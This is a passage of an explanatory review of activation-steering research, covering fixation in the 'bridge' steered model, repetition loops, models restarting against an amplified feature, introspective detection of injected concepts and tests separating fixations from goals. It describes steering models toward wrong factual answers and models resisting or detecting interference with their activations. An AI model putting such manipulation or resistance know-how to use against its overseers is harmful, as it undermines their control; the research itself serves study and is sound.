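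The account also fails when steering is too strong. In Llama 3.1 8B, the S-shaped relationship held for strengths between −3 and 3 with some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 with others. Far outside those ranges, the probability of the matching answer moved toward 50% even after many examples, whereas the equation predicts that strong positive steering and many examples make that answer almost certain. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues did not test vectors from sparse autoencoders, so applying their equation to the bridge clamp requires assuming that it also holds for those vectors.

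In this account, "belief" means that a steered model is like a reader who is convinced that the text is about the bridge and continues it accordingly. Such a reader need not want anything to happen to the bridge or to anyone who hears about it. A desire would favour some outcome, but the equation contains only concepts and their probabilities. The equation can therefore explain a fixation without assuming a goal, which makes it the simpler explanation of the bridge model's replies.

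The close fit does not rule out a desire, because anything that adds a constant to the log-odds of an answer, including a preference for giving that answer, would produce the same curve. A yes-or-no question allows only one way to express the persona, so we cannot tell from it whether the model would look for another way if that one were blocked.

### Attention to the prompt

Another possible explanation is that steering makes the model overlook the request. Since attention takes a weighted average, more weight on some tokens means less on others. In the tests reported in *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and stronger steering moved more of it.

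The researchers then removed the parts of the steering vector that caused this shift. The new method kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities by a factor of five to seven. This is good evidence that the shift in attention was a major cause of the damage.

However, Luo and colleagues changed the queries rather than the residual stream. Queries are the lists of numbers that attention compares with earlier tokens to set the weights, so changing them can act only through those weights. A clamp on the residual stream also alters the information that attention passes on and the input to the small networks, so the same result may not hold for the bridge model.

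Cheng and colleagues provide the closest test for steering in the residual stream. They steered the models but replaced all the attention weights with those from an unsteered run on the same text. The steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. When they instead froze the information that attention passes on, the steering lost 64%. At least for refusal, steering does not need to redirect attention to change what the model does.

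The two findings are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues measured whether the steering worked, while Luo and colleagues also measured what it damaged. Steering could introduce the bridge by one route and weaken the answer by another. There is still no direct evidence that a clamped feature draws attention away from the user's request. The less informative tokens in the query experiments may have been inside the prompt, so those experiments do not show that the model was simply ignoring the user in favour of its own text.

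### Predicting whether steering will work

Researchers often measure a model's steerability as the slope of a straight line relating steering strength to behaviour, as in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). If the true relationship is S-shaped, this slope depends on which part of the curve the chosen strengths cover, and a low value may only mean that the steering was too weak.

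The effect of steering can be partly predicted from the steering vector itself. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when examples with and without the target behaviour are clearly separated along the vector's direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how readily the model's final step, the conversion into token scores, can pick up a concept from the activations. Across 24 families of concepts, this measure correlated with the effect of steering at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Some concepts were present in the activations but not in a form the final step could use, and steering toward them had no effect. This could help explain why the features that best detected a concept on AxBench were no better at steering toward it.

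*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of individual replies. It covers 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, with 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A reply counted as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and included the concept. Across all the steering strengths tested, the success rate was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and method. It was lowest for surface features such as emojis or capital letters.

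Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. They compared the activations for the same tokens with and without steering. The classifier scored about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts it did not see in training. The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the information it used, and the direction in which steering moved the activations mattered more than the distance. The outcome is therefore often predictable before the model has mentioned the subject in full. Feedback from earlier mentions may strengthen a fixation, but it probably does not determine on its own whether one develops.

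The right steering strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. The belief account suggests that it varies between prompts because each prompt gives the subject different starting log-odds. In the worked example, adding 3 to the log-odds raises a subject's probability from 2% to 29% after one prompt and from 29% to 89% after another. Such a difference could explain why the same steering strength worked on one prompt in the Eiffel Tower replication and had no obvious effect on another.

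## Degenerate repetition, with and without steering

Templeton and colleagues found that very strong steering can make a model repeat one token indefinitely. Unsteered language models also fall into loops, and researchers have studied those loops in more detail. The same words keep recurring in both loops and fixations, and this research helps distinguish the two.

The pretzel recipe from the bridge demo showed fixation, but it was still a recipe, and its wording kept changing. If Willison had asked for a poem, he would presumably have received one about the bridge. But once a loop starts, the recent words largely determine the next ones, so a different request would make little difference.

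Researchers usually detect loops by counting repeated sequences. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) counts a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens appear three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. Most fixated replies would not meet this definition, because they return to the subject in new words. Scores based on repeated single words are less reliable, since a fluent reply with "bridge" in every sentence would also score high.

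*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* uses a single-word score but also gives examples that show the difference between a loop and a fixation. Turning up one feature sent the model into a loop, while turning up another, which responds to words about political campaigns, made it keep mentioning "president". In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, turning up all the loop-producing features raised the score on list-making questions from 0.28 to 0.62, compared with 0.29 when the same number of other features were turned up. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers selected the loop-producing features for their high scores. Many of the loop-producing features concerned names, times or mathematics, so a feature with an ordinary subject can produce a loop as well as a fixation.

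### Repetition neurons and induction heads

Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons involved in loops, where a neuron is one of the individual numbers inside each layer's small network. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began with its average over the next 30. A few neurons became much more active, and the strongest kept becoming more active as the loop continued.

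The last layer contained more of these repetition neurons than any other, and the middle layers contained a smaller cluster. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect a repeating pattern and those in the last layer produce the repeated words. They base this on where the neurons are, and the paper leaves open how the two groups differ in function.

The evidence that the neurons contribute to loops is stronger. Setting them to zero from the point where a loop began reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most loops must also have other causes. Raising the neurons' activity in texts that had not looped produced loops. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. Raising the activity of randomly chosen neurons also produced many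 loops, though fewer. A disturbance unrelated to repetition can therefore cause it, which matters for interpreting loops under strong steering.

Some attention heads also copy earlier patterns. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e", the head at the final "e" attends to the "c" that came after the previous "e", which makes another "c" more likely. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified such heads by repeating random 50-token sequences four times and measuring how much attention each head gave to earlier copies of the token due next. This copying often helps a model continue a pattern from examples in its prompt.

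Hiraoka and Inui found only partial support for the natural hypothesis that induction heads detect the pattern and repetition neurons act on it. In Gemma 2B, the two were concentrated in some of the same layers, but in Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B their locations did not match closely.

### Two mechanisms behind similar loops

In 2025, researchers found that similar-looking loops can come from different processes. Using Pythia, a family of small open models, they compared prompts of ordinary text that happened to lead to a loop with prompts that already contained repeated sequences, where copying was the obvious way to continue.

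Copying from examples relied on a small group of attention heads that became more specialized during training. The model's confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle, when it had enough of a pattern to copy. Loops from ordinary text appeared earlier in training and involved many heads, with no clear circuit. In these loops, the model was confident from the first few cycles, and much of its attention went to tokens that carried little information. The researchers interpret these loops as a fallback that the model uses when it cannot retrieve anything relevant from the context.

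They also made the choice of words more random. When the prompt contained several cycles of the examples, the model kept repeating much the same sequence. After several cycles of a loop from ordinary text, it usually kept looping but repeated different words.

The distinction was much less clear in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, and the two processes became more alike as loops continued. The fallback is also an interpretation of the attention pattern that the researchers did not test directly. Luo and colleagues found that steering moved attention towards less informative tokens, so a steered model could fall into the same kind of loop, but their experiments did not establish this.

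### Why loops are hard to leave

Each repeat of a phrase tends to make another repeat more likely. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) calls this the self-reinforcement effect and finds it stronger under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, than under random sampling. The effect is weaker for longer phrases but remains considerable under greedy decoding.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) shows that some sentences are more prone to looping than others. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by the probability a model initially gave them, then repeated each sentence and measured its probability again. Those with higher initial probabilities reached higher probabilities with repetition. Greedy decoding favours probable sentences, so it tends to select those most likely to start a loop.

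These experiments are direct evidence of the kind of feedback that the log-odds account suggests for mentions of a subject. But they concern exact repetition, and a reply that mentions the bridge in new words each time may reinforce itself much less.

Training data partly explain degenerate repetition. Across five datasets from different fields, researchers found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and repetition in the models' output.

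### Loops in reasoning models

Larger models and better training data had made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy.

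Every model looped at low temperatures. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 76% of its responses, and the largest, with 32 billion, in 37%. OpenThinker3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, looped in 30% of responses at a temperature of zero, compared with 4% for the larger teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Pipis and colleagues concluded that imperfect learning is a key cause, since a student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher.

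They used an artificial maze to show how imperfect learning can produce a loop. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, and only one branch reaches the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch is hard. A model that cannot tell the branches apart divides the 0.7 among them:

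probability of each branch = (1 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.14

Returning to the start is now the most likely single action at the junction, even though the training examples usually moved forward. Under greedy decoding, a model with these probabilities goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on such walks and found much the same behaviour. At a temperature of zero, it reached the goal in 5.48% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random.

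Similarly, on a contest problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3 counted the possible pairings correctly but then kept restating how to form a word. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher model the text from just before the final loop, and it continued without getting stuck, so the text alone did not force a loop.

A different kind of loop arose in a maze where the training examples were split evenly among the branches. The transformer learned nearly equal probabilities, but its small errors were consistent over time. The most probable branch stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so under greedy decoding the model kept entering the same dead ends and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. Adding a little randomness to its choices raised this to about 99%. The second most probable branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even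 though greedy decoding never selected it, so the model's earlier choices can't fully explain why its ranking of the branches persisted.

Pipis and colleagues also reproduced self-reinforcement. In the maze with the hard choice, they replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that looped between the start and the junction. The longer the trained model looped, the closer its probability of going back rose towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. So even a little repetitive training text could make loops much harder to leave.

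### Three outcomes of strong steering

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters towards emotions such as happiness and hostility. Jeong names three kinds of result. In surgical steering, the text changed in the intended way and remained coherent. Repetitive collapse produced strings such as "contentment contentment". Explosive steering produced incoherent text, sometimes with words in another language.

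Jeong compared the models by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The table gives the figures for weak and strong steering, with strength measured as a fraction of the residual stream's size.

| Model | Perplexity at strength 0.005 | Perplexity at strength 0.05 | Jeong's category |
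|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruct | 47.5 | 41.4 | Surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruct | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Explosive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | Explosive |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |
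| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruct | 40.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |

The output of the two Gemma 3 models collapsed under strong steering, yet its perplexity fell. Low perplexity often indicates fluent text, but repetition can also produce it. The model that calculates the perplexity is also subject to self-reinforcement, so after a few repeats it gives the next one a high probability. Suppose it gives each of the first 10 tokens of a text a probability of 2%, and each of the next 30, all the same word, a probability of 90%. The perplexity of the first 10 tokens is 50, but that of the whole text is only about 3.

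Perplexity alone cannot separate the three groups. It fell by the largest proportion in the base version of Gemma 2, from 29.8 to 5.0, yet Jeong classed that model's steering as surgical. Determining whether such a fall reflects fluency or repetition requires reading the model's output.

It is also unclear why the models failed in different ways. Jeong attributes repetitive collapse to the limited capacity of models with a billion parameters, but GPT-2 is much smaller and did not collapse. The number of layers may matter, because Jeong added the vector at every layer. If the additions accumulated, a strength of 0.05 would come to about 0.6 times the size of the residual stream in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and 1.4 times in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28. By comparison, the best strength in the Eiffel Tower replication was only about half the size of the activations. But Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers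 and remained in the surgical group, so depth alone cannot explain the difference.

Tests of general ability can miss a breakdown too. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, towards six personas, such as an evil or a humorous one. Strong steering made the text incoherent, but accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except one prone to hallucination. Multiple-choice answers can be very short, so a breakdown may not show in them. Perplexity did not reliably predict the loss of coherence either.

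### High control over broken text

Steering a model's language makes it easy to compare control of the target with the quality of the text. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) made this comparison in seven models, mainly by steering them between English and Chinese, with about 1.32 million outputs across many layers and steering strengths. It measured success for Chinese as the share of characters in Chinese script, so a reply that repeated a single Chinese character to the end would score perfectly.

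Srivastav's maps of repetition show that strong steering in the later layers increasingly produced repetitive text, even where the share of Chinese remained high. All 20 combinations of model and steering direction failed in some way in the later layers when steering was strong enough, typically from about three quarters of the way through the network. The variety of tokens in the output fell in 19 of the 20. Each reply was limited to 40 new tokens, so the maps would miss any loop that began later.

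On a test of 200 school science questions, Qwen 3.5 2B answered 92% correctly without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese on 98% of the questions, and it still answered 80.5% correctly. Strong steering scored best on language because every response contained Chinese, but none included a valid answer.

The later layers may be vulnerable because little of the network remains to adapt the steering to the context. Constant steering near the end of the network raises the scores of much the same tokens at every step. Greedy decoding, which Srivastav used, could then select one of them repeatedly until the repetition reinforces itself. The repetition neurons that Hiraoka and Inui found were also most common in the last layer. But neither study tested this explanation for steered loops.

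Pushes of the same size in random directions would help test whether the loops result from the size of the disturbance. Srivastav used such pushes to check whether steering controlled the output language. In one setting, steering towards Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random push produced only 2.7%. If random pushes caused as many loops as the language direction, the size of the disturbance would be the cause, and we would learn little from the loops about the amplified concept.

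### Persistence without an aim

A loop can continue until the software stops it, and the model can become more likely to repeat itself as the loop goes on. In the maze, the model returns to the start because going back has a higher probability than any single branch. This explains the behavior without assuming that the model is trying to reach the start, although similar persistence in a person might look like determination.

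Loops also respond to disturbance differently from goal-directed behaviour. A commuter who wants to cross the bay changes route when the bridge closes but still heads for the same place. In the Pythia loops that began with ordinary text, making word choice more random often changed the repeated words, but the repetition continued. The behaviour kept its form while its content changed, which is roughly the reverse of what a goal would produce. A fixation resembles a goal more closely because its subject stays the same while the wording adapts to each request. Separate tests are needed to determine whether it would also find a different means to the same outcome.

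Loops do not show that a model lacks goals. Reasoning models that get stuck in loops at a temperature of zero can solve some contest problems at higher temperatures, so a loop may interrupt goal-directed behaviour as it does any other behaviour.

Loops make a count of mentions poor evidence of motivation. A model that writes "contentment" 40 times would score higher than one that wrote a thoughtful letter about being content. Loops can also lower the count. In the Eiffel Tower replication, mentions of the tower became rarer once the text broke down into repeated letters. A rising count could therefore mean a stronger fixation or the start of a collapse, and a falling count could mean that the model has recovered or that it can no longer write the word.

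## How models resist an amplified feature

A steered model sometimes drops the amplified subject partway through a reply and returns to the user's question, even though the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. The return is endogenous because it starts within the model, without anyone reducing the steering or repeating the question. These returns are the most direct evidence on whether a fixation replaces the model's original task or only keeps the model from acting on it.

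### Restarts during steering

The researchers used 38 requests for everyday explanations, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each trial, they picked a random dictionary feature and added it at every token the model wrote. They excluded the 100 features most active in the model's ordinary replies to the request, so that the steered subject would be irrelevant to it. Where the features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract ones, because a drift towards an abstract subject is hard to recognise.

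The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Unsteered models averaged between 87.8 and 91.8. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided a reply into separate attempts only where the model explicitly started again, with words such as "Wait, that's not right". It then scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered subject.

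In one trial, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers amplified a feature for body positions. The model began with an answer about standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

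Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered replies. Roughly half of those restarts led to a better answer, so 3.8% of its steered replies improved. In each of the other four models (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2), fewer than 1% of steered replies improved. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart, so restarts are a response to the steering or to the text it produces.

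The result does not depend on dictionary features. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, 3.6% of 278 replies improved. Restarts were most common when steering was slightly below the calibrated strength, while stronger steering increasingly produced repetition. A model has to drift far enough to need correcting but stay coherent enough to correct itself.

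### What the controls rule out

Off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, so a model can restart without sensing the interference with its activations. The researchers tested this by giving an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered replies as the beginning of its own answer. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same requests, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of replies, and about half of those restarts helped. Continued steering also seems to make a correction less likely to succeed.

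The return to the question could then sustain itself, because a model's own recent words influence what it writes next. McKenzie and colleagues examined this in 447 replies that had recovered. They scored the relevance of the text under three conditions, all with steering active:

| Text before the scored passage | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering, as long as the model's own corrected passage | 30.4 |
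| The model's own off-topic attempt and correction | 54.5 |

The supplied on-topic text raised the score by about 22 points and the natural correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may account for some of the rest because, unlike an ordinary on-topic passage, "I made a mistake" signals that the earlier text should be disregarded. Selection may also contribute. The 447 replies seem to have been chosen because their corrections succeeded, whereas the fresh continuations in the other two conditions could turn out well or badly.

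The researchers also looked for features involved in restarting. They paired each request either with its own reply or with a reply to a different request, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. They then set these features to zero during steering. As a control, they did the same with random features that were active about as often and as strongly. In a separate experiment, they left the 26 features unchanged and added an instruction telling the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself going off topic.

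| Llama 3.3 70B under steering | Replies with a restart | Replies that improved |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features reduced restarts by 25%, and the random control rules out that removing any set of active features would do the same. But most restarts still occurred, so the 26 features cannot be the whole mechanism. They are also a mixed group, and many were more active when the reply matched the request. On 20 new requests, removing all 26 reduced restarts from 9.6% to 5.9%, or from roughly 23 to 14 in about 240 replies per condition. This is weak evidence that the effect carries over to new subjects.

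The instruction made the model restart about four times as often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed near half. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the instruction may simply have made phrases like "wait" more likely. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

### Limits of the comparison between models

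The judge counted only explicit corrections, so a model that gradually returned to the question without saying so would be scored as not recovering. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for silent recovery, but it was unreliable. It gave its highest-rated replies an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human rater gave them 3.3. The true recovery rate could therefore be higher than 3.8% in any of the models, and the smaller ones might recover silently more often than they restart.

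The results also cannot show that size produces resistance. Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the five models, but it was also trained differently from the others and had a different architecture from the Gemma models. The researchers steered it 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%. They chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer examples of resistance, and steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model can correct the disturbance. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, so the rates may be quite different in current models.

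### Whether models notice an injected concept

The prefilling control shows that a model can correct itself without detecting the steering, but it leaves open whether models can detect it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) tested this directly. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply, as a model steered to obsess about something might do after a few sentences.

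At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

The failed trials more closely resemble the bridge demo. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Under stronger steering, it fixated on the concept and no longer answered the question. In one trial with an injection at a later layer, it first denied an injection, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd" and then reported the concept correctly. This late correction resembles the restarts in Llama, and the word the model had already written could have prompted it.

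Later experiments confirm that some models react to injections, but suggest that they detect little more than that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, with no false reports in a small number of control trials. The models often named the wrong concept, and "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers. When the steering stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially with steering in the later layers. Much of the correct naming may therefore come from the steering acting directly on the answer.

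In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition close to the bridge demo. They wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but left the activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified this as an injection too. Even when "manipulation of the text" was offered as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. Their reports are explained at least as well by a general sensitivity to something unusual as by an ability to monitor their own activations.

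Detection also depends heavily on training and prompting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B has features that promote a default answer of "no". An injection activates many other features, which together suppress that default and allow the model to report the injection. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, did not distinguish injections from control trials. In OLMo models, detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection even when its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of one. Prompting the model with a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

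Noticing an injection does not by itself help a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report steering, and the best detected 95.5% of injections of concepts that were not in its training. When they steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often than before the training, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering had often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training may also have weakened the models in other ways. These experiments are good evidence that some models can report steering, but only indirect evidence about whether models can recover from a fixation.

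### The Gemma test and reports about the bridge model

An informal test in the blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that larger models may be harder to steer into a false answer. The post's author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector came from the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. Smaller models began to answer "owl" while they could still solve simple programming problems. Larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

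This is weak evidence of resistance. A model that breaks down has not returned to its task, and the same result would occur if the vector represented "owl" poorly in the larger models. The contrast with "hawk" also left out the correct answer. Two further questions that included it gave a similar pattern, but only in the three smaller models. The programming test had only five questions. The steering was towards a specific false fact, so the result may not apply to a feature that only introduces a subject.

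Reports that the bridge model struggled against its fixation are weaker still. A commenter on the same post recalls that Golden Gate Claude often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded, but that users could also get it into a state where it wanted only to praise the bridge. The comment includes no transcripts, so readers cannot check how often either happened or what the user had said just before. In the conversation that riceissa recorded, the model admitted its failure and still kept talking about the bridge. The model can therefore apologize without recovering, and describing it as "fighting" the feature assumes a motive that the text alone cannot establish.

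### The task beneath the fixation

The restarts in Llama support the more limited conclusion that the original task remained active enough during steering to shape the reply again. After several sentences about body positions, the model went back to explaining probability while the steering was still on. To do this, it must still have had access to the question and the ability to answer it, which a feature for body positions does not provide. This fits the arithmetic of moderate steering, which reduces the ordinary content of the residual stream without removing it.

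With the instruction to get back on track, the share of replies that improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. At least some of the replies that would otherwise have stayed off topic were therefore recoverable, so the low rate of recovery does not show that the task had disappeared in them. But the instruction also gave the model an extra reason to stay on topic, so the increase does not measure how often the task was active without the instruction.

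This is less certain for the bridge model. McKenzie and colleagues steered only the tokens the model wrote, so later tokens could still draw on the intact activations from the user's request. Anthropic also clamped the feature on the request's tokens. The bridge model still produced numbered steps when Willison asked for a recipe, so it too must have retained at least part of the task.

One sign that a system has a goal is that it returns to the same aim after being disturbed. In these experiments, the amplified subject draws the model off topic, and the model returns to answering the user's question. If the steered model has anything like a goal, it is to answer the question rather than to talk about the amplified subject.

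### Error repair without a competing aim

The recovery may not require a goal. Human writing contains many corrections, so a model trained to continue it should give "wait" a higher probability after a passage that plainly fails to answer the question. The prefilling control supports this explanation, because an unsteered model corrected off-topic text it had not written. This explanation still requires the task to remain active, since the question determines what counts as an error, but it does not require the model to favour one outcome over another.

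A network can also correct a change to its activations before it produces any words. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) changed activations by known amounts and measured how later layers moved them. Activations from natural text lay in regions where the layers drew nearby points closer together, and artificial activations gradually behaved more like natural ones as they passed through the network. The researchers compare this to a dead trout, whose body can swim upstream in turbulent water without any control from the fish. The layers could likewise correct a small change without any part of the network monitoring for errors.

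A larger push can move the activations into a different region. When Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token of a reply to a harmless question, Llama 3 8B refused to answer, and the activations of the following tokens also fell in the region associated with refusal. This helps explain why weak steering often has no effect and why a successfully steered model can remain fluent. It is less helpful in explaining why a model returns to the user's question, because a fluent passage about body positions is also natural text. The layers would move such a passage back to the topic of probability only if information from the question drew it there, and the researchers removed the surrounding context in many of their measurements.

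The post's author suspects that redundant recall explains the Gemma test result. If a larger model retrieves the fact that a caracara is a falcon through several layers, steering at one layer may disrupt some of those routes and leave others working. The model would then keep answering correctly until the steering was strong enough to damage its output generally. Nobody has traced these routes in the Gemma models, but the explanation requires only that a model stores facts and can retrieve them in more than one way.

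Error repair is currently the better-supported explanation, because the restart also occurred in the prefilling control, where there was no steering to resist. The main result it does not yet explain is that the text is better after a natural correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction may activate further mechanisms, or that the model may use the steering itself as a sign of what to suppress. Either would make the resistance more active than ordinary repair, but their experiments cannot rule out that the text improves simply because the correction is well worded.

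## What separates a fixation from a goal

The restarts in Llama could reflect either a goal of answering the question or a learned habit of correcting bad text. Distinguishing them requires situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour. A system with a goal changes its means to suit the circumstances, so experiments can look for a goal by changing the circumstances and checking whether the model adapts.

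| Test | What a goal predicts | What a fixation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual means | The system finds another means to the same outcome | It repeats the old behaviour or drifts to something closely associated with it |
| Offer more of the outcome later in return for less now | It accepts the short-term cost | The subject comes up at once, whatever follows |
| Change its beliefs about how to reach the outcome | Its actions change to match | Its actions stay much the same |
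| Put it in a new setting | Its skills survive and serve the outcome | Its skills may survive, but they do not serve the subject |

The commuter who takes the ferry when the bridge is closed passes the first test and would pass the others too. On an ordinary day, the commuter may drive ten minutes away from the bridge in order to reach it. If the radio wrongly reports a closure, the commuter goes to the ferry, because the commuter acts on beliefs about the bridge, not on its actual state. In a borrowed car, the commuter still gets across the bay.

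A short-term sacrifice counts only if the system gives up some of the outcome itself. When the bridge model spoiled a pretzel recipe by adding the bridge, the reply became less useful, but the model gave up no mentions of the bridge. Passing only one of the four tests is weak evidence of a goal. A heating system with a backup boiler switches to another means when the main boiler fails, and few people would say it has much of a goal. If a system passes all four tests under changes that nobody prepared it for, that is harder to explain without a goal.

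### Goals and the observer

None of these tests depends on whether the system feels a desire. Similarly, in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model as performing some task well, without further tuning. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and the model need not represent any of them internally.

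One objection is that goals then depend on who is watching and which descriptions they try. Behaviour can also mislead because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get around both problems by examining a model's activations as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move one square at a time to a marked goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell as the grids became larger and more cluttered. It did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid or swapped the start and the goal.

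In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. An agent can therefore pursue a goal and have something like a mild fixation at the same time.

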